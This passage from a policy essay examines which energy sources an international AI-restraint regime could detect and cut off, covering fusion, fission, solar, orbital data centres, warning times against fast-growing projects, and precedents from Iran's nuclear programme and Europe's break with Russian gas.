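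Magnets depend on superconducting tape, which carries very large currents with almost no loss when cold. Few companies make it in quantity. volny.centrum.cz's *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru* reports that Commonwealth ordered more than 10,000 km from the Japanese firm Fujikura, which is expanding its factories to supply it. Helion, an American rival, depends on special high-power switches. OKDiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* reports Helion's claim that only suppliers outside the United States make switches good enough for its machines. In October 2026, the US government signed a letter of intent to give Helion up to $175 million for research on such components, and that research could end the dependence.

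An embargo on tape or switches would have little effect on a plant that already had them. However, fast neutrons damage the inner walls of a deuterium-tritium machine, so the operator would have to replace those walls every few years. Without spare parts, the operator would eventually have to shut the plant down.

### Fusion plans and results in late 2026

By late 2026 no fusion machine was known to have produced more electricity than it used. The only one to release more fusion energy than its target received (Q > 1) was the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California. In December 2022, 2.05 MJ of laser light produced 3.15 MJ of fusion energy there, but the lasers drew about 300 MJ from the grid.

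Commonwealth wants its demonstration tokamak, SPARC, to be next. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reported that SPARC was about 80% complete in July 2026, with no announced completion date. In August, the company expected to start it within months. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that engineers had tested 13 of SPARC's main magnets and found them nearly identical.

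Shankland works for Commonwealth, which is a reason to discount his optimism somewhat, but the company has now built the magnets, the part early reviewers had doubted most. The tests do not show whether a plant could breed its own tritium or run for months without repairs. Commonwealth plans to exceed Q = 1 with SPARC in 2027 and to supply electricity from its first ARC plant, in Virginia, in the early 2030s.

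Helion's machines are designed to fire plasma (hot, electrically charged fuel) in short pulses and recover electricity directly from the changing magnetic field, without a steam turbine. The company eventually wants to use deuterium and helium-3, a rare gas it plans to make from deuterium. Helion (2026) announced in February that its Polaris prototype had produced measurable deuterium-tritium fusion and reached 150 million °C, both firsts for a private company.

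Helion's power plant is less certain. The company has a contract to supply Microsoft from a 50 MW plant called Orion. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that Helion had removed its prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028 and now promised only "initial operations" that year. An executive said Orion would not reach 50 MW in 2028. Helion had also lowered its goal for Polaris from producing more electricity than the machine uses to demonstrating some electricity from fusion.

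Two plasma physicists published doubts about the design in 2026. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably would not release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion needs the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than its electrons, and Karl Lackner argued that they could not. Helion replied that it recovers electricity more efficiently than older estimates assume and can finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. A public measurement of net electricity would settle most of the dispute, but Helion has not produced one.

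ITER, the international tokamak in southern France, is much larger and slower. 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* reports that the last major part of its core arrived in October 2026, by which time workers had installed six of nine modules. ITER is scheduled to begin operation in 2034 and use deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. It is an experiment and will not supply electricity.

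China may have a result sooner. Its BEST tokamak in Hefei is due to be completed at the end of 2027, and Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* dates its demonstration of power generation with deuterium-tritium fuel to around 2030.

On these schedules, fusion would contribute little to the world's electricity before the late 2030s. Capable AI might speed up the engineering, but a regime that began in the next few years could not count on fusion to concentrate the power supply.

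### Could anyone hide a fusion plant?

Glaser and Goldston examined whether a state could secretly use fusion to make plutonium or uranium-233 for weapons. They see "no credible risk" of anyone building and running a gigawatt-scale fusion plant in secret. They offer little argument for this, but the amount of waste heat supports it. Even ARC would have to shed about 700 MW of heat, 70 times the 10 MW detection floor for data centres.

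They look more closely at a small device that would produce only 1.8 MW of fusion power while drawing about 40 MW from the grid. It would need a large power line, buildings full of electrical equipment, substantial cooling and heavy shielding. It would also leak traces of tritium that inspectors could detect tens of kilometres away. They conclude that nobody could credibly build and run it in secret.

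That finding is only partly reassuring for a restraint regime, because the device uses more electricity than it generates. It needs a power line and much of its cooling because it draws 40 MW. A successful small plant would generate its own electricity after starting, so it might need no large grid connection. It would still leak tritium, but only someone with instruments nearby could detect the leaks.

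Glaser and Goldston argue that others could disable a fusion plant fairly safely. The refrigeration plant for the magnets, the power equipment and the cooling towers stand well away from the reactor, and destroying any of them would stop it with little risk of contamination. Attacking a fission plant is far more dangerous. A threat to attack a fusion plant would therefore be more believable, although the attack would still be an act of war.

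The legal basis for inspecting fusion plants is weak. A normal fusion plant contains no uranium or plutonium, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not control tritium. In 2022, Goldston was still calling for a legal framework covering safeguards at fusion plants and controls on tritium. US regulators put fusion in the same category as particle accelerators and hospitals, according to *US company gets approval to build the world's first fusion power plant* (Paleja, 2026). That may be sensible for safety, but it gives inspectors much less to build on than the rules for fission do.

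### If fusion machines become small

Stronger magnets are already making tokamaks smaller. Fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field if the plasma's pressure stays in the same proportion to the magnetic pressure. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 tesla for ITER, so each cubic metre of its plasma could produce about 28 times as much power.

A deuterium-tritium machine can shrink only so far, because it takes a thick layer of material to absorb fast neutrons. In the design that Glaser and Goldston use, the blanket, shielding, vessel and magnets together are 2.0 to 2.3 metres thick. Such a machine would be several metres across even if its plasma were tiny. Helion's preferred fuel releases fewer neutrons and needs no lithium blanket, which is one reason its machines could be smaller. Helion's Polaris machine is 19 metres long.

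Factories can also mass-produce parts for large plants. *300 маленьких магнитов и 12 больших* (2026) describes a design by the American company Thea Energy that replaces the twisted coils of one type of fusion machine with 12 large flat coils and about 300 small adjustable magnets. Workers could replace the small magnets one at a time. The design might make fusion plants much quicker to build, but each would still be a large installation that others could find.

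A complete fusion machine that could be delivered on a few lorries would be far worse for a restraint regime. At ARC's efficiency, a 50 MW unit would use about 5 kg of deuterium a year, so its owner could store a lifetime's supply in one room. Generating the same steady power with Binder's thin solar film would take 1.25 square kilometres, visible to satellites. The fusion machine would also work at night, near the poles and perhaps underground, although it and the computers it powered would still have to release their heat.

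The regime would then have to control the factories, much as it would control chip plants, and keep a record of every machine they sold. Controlling the supply of spare parts might give it some influence after the sale. Nobody knows whether such a machine is possible, since nobody has yet made a large one that works.

### Fission plants

Nuclear fission is the most closely controlled source of power today. Reactors run on fuel that governments license, measure and guard, and regulators can order a plant to shut down. Four suppliers, in Russia, China and western Europe, do nearly all the world's commercial uranium enrichment. Nuclear plants are also easy to notice, and most take at least five years to build.

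A gas plant stops within minutes when its pipeline valve is closed, but stopping fuel deliveries to a nuclear reactor takes much longer to have any effect. A typical 1 GW reactor uses about 20 to 25 tonnes of enriched uranium a year and refuels every 12 to 24 months, so it could run for a year or more after its last delivery. The fuel is so compact that a state could also stockpile enough for a decade.

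Nuclear inspections are weakest in the countries where a restraint regime would need them most. Countries without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all their civilian nuclear material, but the recognised nuclear powers, including the United States, China and Russia, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. They could also run a reactor without anyone else's fuel or permission. Another power could see the plant but could shut it down only by force.

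Small modular reactors, which factories would build in sections, could spread fission to many more sites. Some are fairly large, such as the 300 MW units that Ontario has started building. Westinghouse designed its much smaller eVinci reactor to produce about 5 MW for at least eight years without refuelling. Two of those could run a site at the 10 MW detection floor for longer than most of today's chips will stay useful, and a fuel embargo would not affect the site during that time. Regulators would know where each reactor went when it left the factory, if the government wanted them to. Small reactors therefore weaken the ability to cut off supply more than the ability to track it.

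### Solar and storage in practice

Solar power is growing faster than any other source of electricity. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, counted about 600 GW of new solar capacity in 2024. If that capacity produces 15% of its rated output on average, it adds an average of 90 GW. According to the *Global Electricity Review 2025* by Ember, an energy think tank, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and its output had doubled in three years. This growth is much slower than the doubling in weeks that Binder thinks possible, but far faster than any recent expansion of nuclear power.

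Batteries are now cheap enough to store much of this power for use at night. BloombergNEF put the average price of battery packs for stationary storage at $70 per kWh in 2025, 45% lower than a year earlier. A complete storage project costs more because it also needs installation and a grid connection. In October 2025, Ember estimated this full cost at about $125 per kWh for large projects outside China and the United States.

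Ember also calculated the cost of nearly continuous solar power in *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here and it changes everything* (2025). In Las Vegas, 5 to 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries could supply 97% of a steady 1 GW, at about $104 per MWh. The missing 3% equals about 11 days of full demand a year. Unlike a hospital, a training run could cope with this shortfall by pausing on cloudy days.

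At that price, a year of near-continuous solar power for a 1 GW data centre would cost about $0.9 billion. Thomas's estimate for AI data centres implies that a site that size would earn revenue of $10 to $12 billion a year. A company could therefore afford to run the site on solar power without the grid, at least in a desert. In cloudier places it would need far more panels or a backup supply, because batteries sized for one night do not help much through a dark winter.

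Cheap solar power can still come from very large plants. In Abu Dhabi, the state-owned developer Masdar is building 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW from 2027. A few people at a substation could disconnect it from the public grid as easily as they could a coal plant. The International Energy Agency's *Renewables 2025* expects homes, businesses and other small users to install around 40% of new solar capacity over the rest of the decade, which would leave most of the growth to utility-scale plants.

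Robot labour could shift the balance towards small plants. In the United States, rooftop solar on a house costs at least twice as much per watt as utility-scale solar, and much of the difference comes from labour, permits and finding customers. Cheap robots would reduce the cost of both, and should do so more for rooftop solar.

Rooftop solar panels are not much use to a project concentrated at one site. If an average house had 5 kW of panels producing 15% of their rating, a 1 GW data centre would need the output of about 1.3 million houses. That power could reach the data centre only through the public grid, where the utility could cut it off. Rooftop power helps a violator mainly when the machines are as dispersed as the panels.

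### Pakistan's rooftops

Pakistan shows how quickly small installations can spread when people have a reason to leave the grid. Grid electricity became much more expensive in the early 2020s and power cuts were common, while Chinese solar panels became very cheap. In 2024 the country imported about 17 GW of panels, according to Ember, while the national grid had about 46 GW of generating capacity.

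Families, farmers and factory owners, with no overall plan, bought panels from local traders and put them on roofs or beside wells. By the end of 2024, customers had registered only about 4 GW with their utilities under the scheme that paid them for surplus power. Many of the other panels appeared in utility records only as a fall in demand. Grid companies still had to pay power stations under long contracts, so they had to recover the money from fewer sales, which gave the remaining customers another reason to leave.

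Pakistan is also importing batteries. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favours renewable energy, estimated that the country imported 1.25 GWh of lithium-ion batteries in 2024 and could import far more by 2030.

The government could still act at the border, and in 2025 it introduced a 10% sales tax on imported panels. Foreign analysts learned about the boom largely from Chinese export records. A restraint regime could use the same records to see how many panels a country had bought, but not where they went. Six gigawatts of panels, enough for a steady 1 GW in a sunny place, would be about a third of Pakistan's imports that year and 1% of the world's installations. A buyer who spread the orders over a few years would probably attract no attention until the panels were installed in a field.

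Pakistan's solar panels did not power any forbidden project, and pooling their output for one would have required the grid that their owners were trying to avoid. The country's experience is more relevant to small computing sites, whose panels and batteries would look like those of thousands of ordinary businesses.

### Solar power and computing in orbit

Satellites already run on solar power and have no grid to disconnect from. In an orbit that follows the line between day and night, a satellite stays in sunlight almost all the time and needs little energy storage. *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (NSDPI, 2026), a report from a policy institute at the University of Virginia, says a solar panel in such an orbit can produce about eight times as much electricity as the same panel on the ground. The report also describes how companies and governments hope to use this power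 for AI.

The largest plan is by SpaceX, which applied to American regulators in January 2026 to launch up to one million satellites for orbital data centres. They accepted the application for review within five days. In the cost model that the institute uses, a current Starlink design produces 27 kW. At that output, a million satellites would supply 27 GW in full sunlight, nearly as much power as all the world's AI data centres had at the end of 2025.

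The early hardware is tiny by comparison. China put the first 12 satellites of its Three-Body Computing Constellation into orbit in May 2025, and the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 GPU that November. The Virginia institute expects Chinese orbital computing to serve both military and commercial purposes.

Cost is the main obstacle. In the model by the engineer Andrew McCalip, a 1 GW orbital data centre costs $135.6 billion over five years, against $16.6 billion on the ground, excluding chips in both cases. Launch accounts for more than half of the orbital figure. Cutting the launch price from $1,600 to $1 per kilogram would reduce the total to $58.9 billion, which implies that the satellites weigh about 48,000 tonnes. Launching them would take about 480 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tonnes. With much lighter and cheaper satellites and launches at $30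 per kilogram, the orbital data centre would cost $15.4 billion, slightly less than the ground-based one. The report calls that launch price ambitious even for 2040.

A project like this could not stay secret. Infrared satellites detect launches, and radar and telescopes follow objects in orbit. The satellites would also be large, since they can lose heat only by radiating it. A flat, two-sided radiator at 300 kelvin gives off at most about 920 watts per square metre, so removing 1 GW of heat takes at least 1.1 square kilometres of radiators. The solar panels would cover several square kilometres more.

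Launch is also a chokepoint for now, because few organisations can put thousands of tonnes into orbit and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. A government could stop a company by refusing to license its launches. However, states with their own large rockets would not need anyone's permission, and a restraint regime would most need to restrain those states.

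Once the satellites are in orbit, nobody can cut off their power without attacking them. Other countries could bar them from using ground stations on their territory, but the operator could use its own. The institute notes that an enemy could not disable a large constellation with a single strike. Debris from destroyed satellites would also threaten everyone else's satellites. A ban on further launches would take years to have much effect, because the chips would need replacing only every five or six years.

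Some engineers would rather beam power from orbit to the ground as microwaves. This supply would be easier to control, because the satellite's operator could turn off the beam, and the receiving antenna would probably be kilometres wide. A country that bought its power this way would depend on the satellite's owner.

### How the sources compare

The table is for a project of about 1 GW, except where a row lists a smaller source. An attack does not count as a cut-off. The entries for small reactors and fusion depend on machines that companies have not yet built in quantity.

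| Source | Visibility | Ease of cut-off | Speed of expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fission plant | Very high | High for its own government; a foreign fuel embargo takes a year or more | Usually at least five years per plant |
| Small fission reactor | High at 300 MW, much lower at 5 MW | High for its own government; some designs need no fuel for years | Unproven; could be fast with factory production |
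| Large fusion plant | Very high | Low once it breeds its own tritium, apart from spare parts | Little before the late 2030s; tritium may then limit growth |
| Small fusion machine | Possibly low | Low after delivery, apart from spare parts | Unknown; possibly very fast |
| On-site gas plant | High | High at the pipeline valve | Months to a few years |
| Solar farm that supplies the project through the grid | High, though the user may be hard to identify | High at the project's substation | One to three years |
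| Solar farm and batteries beside the project | High | Very low after delivery | One to three years now; possibly much faster with robots |
| Rooftop panels and batteries | Roofs are visible, but their number hides the user | Very low for small dispersed sites; high if the power must cross the grid | Days per roof; 17 GW of imports in one year in Pakistan |
| Orbital solar and computing | Very high | High before launch for a company, low for a state with its own rockets; very low in orbit | Limited by launch capacity and cost |

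## Whether rival states could keep such a regime going

A Texas utility can disconnect a company's data centre. If the United States government were secretly running that data centre, the utility would probably never receive an order to disconnect it, and no government in Beijing or Brussels could issue one. Foreign governments would be just as unable to cut the power to China's data centres. China imports most of its oil, but it generates nearly all its electricity at home, mainly from coal, hydropower, wind and solar.

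Against a great power, large energy installations are therefore useful mainly as evidence. Other governments can tell from a substation and rows of cooling towers that something large is running, but to stop it they need inspections, sanctions, trade cut-offs or, as a last resort, force. Scher and colleagues accept that detecting secret breaches does nothing to prevent open ones, which members of their coalition would first meet with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then use other means to disrupt the project. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would deter a violator.

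The other parties would usually send inspectors before acting, because a satellite image rarely shows what a building is for. A government can turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues suggest that the other parties could then presume a breach, as sometimes happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This would let them act without proof, but sometimes against a state that was only protecting an ordinary military secret.

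### How much warning a breach would give

Suppose that other powers notice a self-expanding industrial project when it uses 1 GW, and that nobody can reverse it once it reaches 1 TW, more than a quarter of the world's present electricity supply. If the project doubles every T, the time between two sizes is

t = T × log₂(final power ÷ starting power)

Growing a thousandfold takes almost exactly ten doublings. The table uses two doubling times from Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*: 1.4 years for an automated economy that runs on today's solar technology, and 16 days for a solar power system designed for rapid growth.

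| Growth | Doublings | Doubling every 1.4 years | Doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW to 100 GW | 6.6 | 9.3 years | 106 days |
| 1 GW to 1 TW | 10.0 | 14 years | 160 days |
| 10 MW to 1 TW | 16.6 | 23 years | 266 days |

Better detection helps much less when growth is fast. Finding a project at a tenth of the size gives 4.7 more years of warning at the slower rate, but only 53 more days at the faster one. Nobody knows where the point of no return lies. If it came at 100 GW, the faster rate would leave three and a half months of warning.

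The 16-day figure assumes a complete set of automated factories. Assembling those would probably take years, and other powers would have their best chance to intervene during that time.

### How long the response to Iran took

Iran's nuclear programme is a well-documented case of states finding a hidden project and responding to it. The times below count from August 2002, when an exile group announced that Iran had a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The dates come mostly from the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023). The last column shows how large a project would have become if other powers had discovered it at 1 GW on the same day and it had then doubled every 1.4 years.

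| Step | Time since the announcement | Size of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visits Natanz, February 2003 | 6 months | 1.3 GW |
| IAEA board calls on Iran to suspend enrichment, September 2003 | 1.1 years | 1.7 GW |
| Board finds Iran in non-compliance, September 2005 | 3.1 years | 4.7 GW |
| UN Security Council imposes its first sanctions, December 2006 | 4.4 years | 9 GW |
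| Iran and six powers agree on limits, July 2015 | 12.9 years | 600 GW |

If the project had grown at the slower rate, sanctions would have begun while it was still small, but the final agreement would have come dangerously late. At the faster rate, the project would have passed 1 TW before the head of the IAEA reached the site.

The comparison is a little unfair because the diplomats had reason to think they had time. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran could not make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon before 2010. Governments can move much faster when they are frightened. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days, less than one doubling in the fast case. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes Robert F. Kennedy's view that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to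 help in such a crisis, but think human thought and institutional timetables would still slow decisions.

States could save time by agreeing on the response in advance. Under the "snapback" procedure in the 2015 agreement with Iran, any of the main parties could restore the old UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no member could veto their return. Thirty days is less than two doublings even in the fast case. France, Germany and Britain used the procedure in August 2025, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions had legally returned, and sanctions need governments to enforce them.

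The agreement had begun to fail long before that, after the United States withdrew in May 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Secret cheating was not the cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), official reports found that Iran was meeting its commitments until July 2019. Iran then began to exceed the limits. A regime among rival states has to survive changes of government in the countries that enforce it, as well as breaches by the countries being monitored.

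The regime would also have to restrain states much stronger than Iran. The United States, China and Russia can each veto Security Council sanctions against themselves, and their economies are harder to isolate than Iran's.

### What force achieved

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging its known enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The US Director of National Intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had not resumed enrichment.

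They also left inspectors unable to see most of what they could see before. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the fate of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, not far below weapons grade, has been uncertain ever since. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, in 2025 but has never let inspectors in, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). After a second war began in February 2026, the IAEA stopped nearly all its inspections in Iran. The United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing Iran in November to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

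Bombing a project that can rebuild itself may gain very little time. Destroying half of it would set it back by one doubling, which takes 1.4 years at the slower rate and 16 days at the faster one. Destroying 99% would set it back by about nine years at the slower rate or 106 days at the faster one. The attackers could gain more time by hitting a factory that the builder could not quickly replace, or by attacking again whenever rebuilding began.

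Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers could still deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. The threat might well make a government hesitate. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but carrying out the threat against a state that has them could start a war as destructive as anything the regime was meant to prevent.

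### Russian gas and Europe

Sanctions and trade cut-offs are less dangerous than bombing, and Europe's break with Russian gas shows how much pressure large economies can put on each other by cutting off energy. Russia's share of EU pipeline gas imports fell from around 40% in 2021 to 6% in 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* Including liquefied natural gas (LNG), Russia still supplied about 12% of EU gas imports in 2025. Total imports of Russian gas fell from over 150 billion cubic metres to 36 billion over the same period, and the EU plans to end them by the end of 2027.

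Most of the fall in EU imports of Russian gas came quickly. In YCharts' monthly series *European Union Natural Gas Imports from Russia*, imports drop by about three quarters between March and September 2022. Russia caused much of this by reducing and then stopping its deliveries, while European buyers were already looking for other suppliers.

Extra gas from the United States and Norway eventually replaced nearly 60% of what Russia had stopped supplying. Lower demand covered much of the rest, since Europeans used 19% less gas in 2024 than in 2021. Germany, which had no LNG terminal when the war began, opened its first in December 2022.

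The adjustment was very expensive. In August 2022 the European benchmark gas price briefly passed €300 per MWh, compared with about €20 in early 2021. By early 2023, EU governments had set aside about €650 billion to protect consumers from high energy prices, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. But they continued to support Ukraine, and Russia lost its best customer. In 2023 its state gas company, Gazprom, reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years.

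Europe also developed a new dependence on American LNG. Rigzone's *LNG Made Up 45 Percent of EU Gas Imports in 2025* (2026) puts the American share of the EU's LNG at 57.9%. Ecologic Institute's *Europe's Selective Blindness on Gas* criticizes EU law for treating "diversification" as little more than ending imports from Russia. A restraint regime could use such a dependence later, but by then a different government would control the supply.

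Energy pressure would probably work less well against a forbidden project than it did against Europe. A gas-fired 1 GW site needs about 2 billion cubic metres of gas a year, under 1% of what the EU imports. An embargo hurts the whole country, but the government decides who goes without. A government that lost half its gas could still run the site by making households and factories use less. A gas embargo would not affect solar-powered projects.

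Cut-offs look more promising for goods that buyers cannot easily replace. Europe could turn to other gas exporters, but a state that lost access to the most advanced chipmaking machines could not buy them elsewhere.

### Who would accept a ceiling on energy

A ceiling on each country's total energy use would be the simplest limit to check, but it would also limit living standards. The average American uses about 9 kW of energy in all forms, and the average Indian less than 1 kW. Bringing everyone up to the American level would take about 74 TW, four times what the world uses now. Capping world energy use at today's total would keep poorer countries poor unless richer ones cut back.

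Poorer countries would almost certainly refuse an energy ceiling. They refused binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required only richer countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. A ceiling would raise the same dispute, with more at stake.

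Rich countries would be tempted to break it too. In the interview that Grilo reposted, Damon Binder discusses why competition makes such restraint unstable. If two economies of equal size promised to hold back, but one grew by 3% a year while the other doubled every 1.4 years, the second would be 26 times as large as the first after seven years. Even the suspicion that a rival was doing this might end the agreement.

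An agreement could limit particular uses of energy instead of total use. It could, for example, cap the power of each computing site while letting homes, hospitals and ordinary factories use as much as they liked. This would be much fairer than capping the total, but inspectors would have to find out what each large site was doing.

States could also limit how fast energy use grows. China's electricity output roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, one of the fastest expansions any large country has managed, and it still took about six years to double. A limit slightly above that rate would let poor countries develop but forbid an economy that doubled every year. However, violations would be slow to show up. China now adds around 50 GW of average electricity output in a year of 5% growth, so an expansion that started at 1 GW could go unnoticed in the national figures until it was dozens of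 times larger. In the fast case, it would grow that much in three months.

### Who does the monitoring

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would be the first members of its governing council. Others might join later, but a small council could change the rules quickly as technology advanced. Every other country would then live under limits that two governments could rewrite, and would depend largely on those governments' satellites and analysts to learn who had broken the limits.

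Monitors can also misuse what they learn. In the 1990s American intelligence agencies used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to collect information for their own purposes, which helped discredit the inspectors. A rival with a detailed record of a country's power use would know which factories mattered most and where to strike them.

Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligent AI, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a good argument for accepting some risk of abuse, but it does little to show how to keep that risk small for decades. To limit the risk, they suggest shared control by several countries, narrowly defined powers, and openness about how officials use them.

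Baker and colleagues propose more specific safeguards. They would monitor only computing that uses thousands of AI chips for months, have rival states examine the monitoring devices together, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action. The approval rule protects against a false accusation, but it also lets a violator's allies delay the response.

Sharing the raw data would help countries without large intelligence services. The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has more than 300 stations and sends their readings to every member state. It detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, although the treaty has never come into force. Countries could share satellite images of power plants and cooling equipment in a similar way, since any country could check them. Readings from inside a site are more sensitive, and they would have to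 come from a meter that all sides trusted, because the site's owner could otherwise falsify them.

The regime needs the consent of many states, or the means to compel them, because an agreement between the two strongest powers would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

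### How long the regime could last

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, which shows that rivals can keep an unequal arrangement going for half a century. Its record is imperfect. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Small yearly risks add up over a long pause. A regime with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting the ten thousand years that MacAskill once imagined, a regime would need an average yearly risk of no more than about 1 in 14,000. No political institution's record could justify confidence in a risk that low.

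Technical progress would increase the risk. As it takes less power to reach a fixed level of AI ability, detection gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement also becomes more expensive, because many more people can break the rules. Large-scale industry and rocket launches should remain visible for much longer.

This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research, including any that could undermine verification. Steady progress in algorithms would give some warning, but a sudden jump might not. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. An advance that large would immediately reduce a 70 MW project's power needs to below the 10 MW detection floor. If progress continued long enough, ordinary home computers could become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone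 could or should monitor those.

A regime that depended on cutting off power would have reason to hold back cheap solar film, long-lasting batteries and small reactors, because each helps a project do without outside suppliers. Poorer countries need these technologies most, and they would also do the most to limit climate change. Few governments would agree to suppress them, and it would be hard to argue that they should.

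Restricting the equipment for very fast growth might be easier to defend. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, though they prefer to keep existing chips for safe uses. A regime could similarly ban anyone from assembling a complete, automated set of factories that can copy itself. Countries could still use solar panels and robots, but a violator would have to build the missing factories first.

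Scher and colleagues would enforce limits on research through interviews, informants and intelligence, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. That number is small enough to make the idea plausible today. But once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project will need very few people, so fewer might report it.
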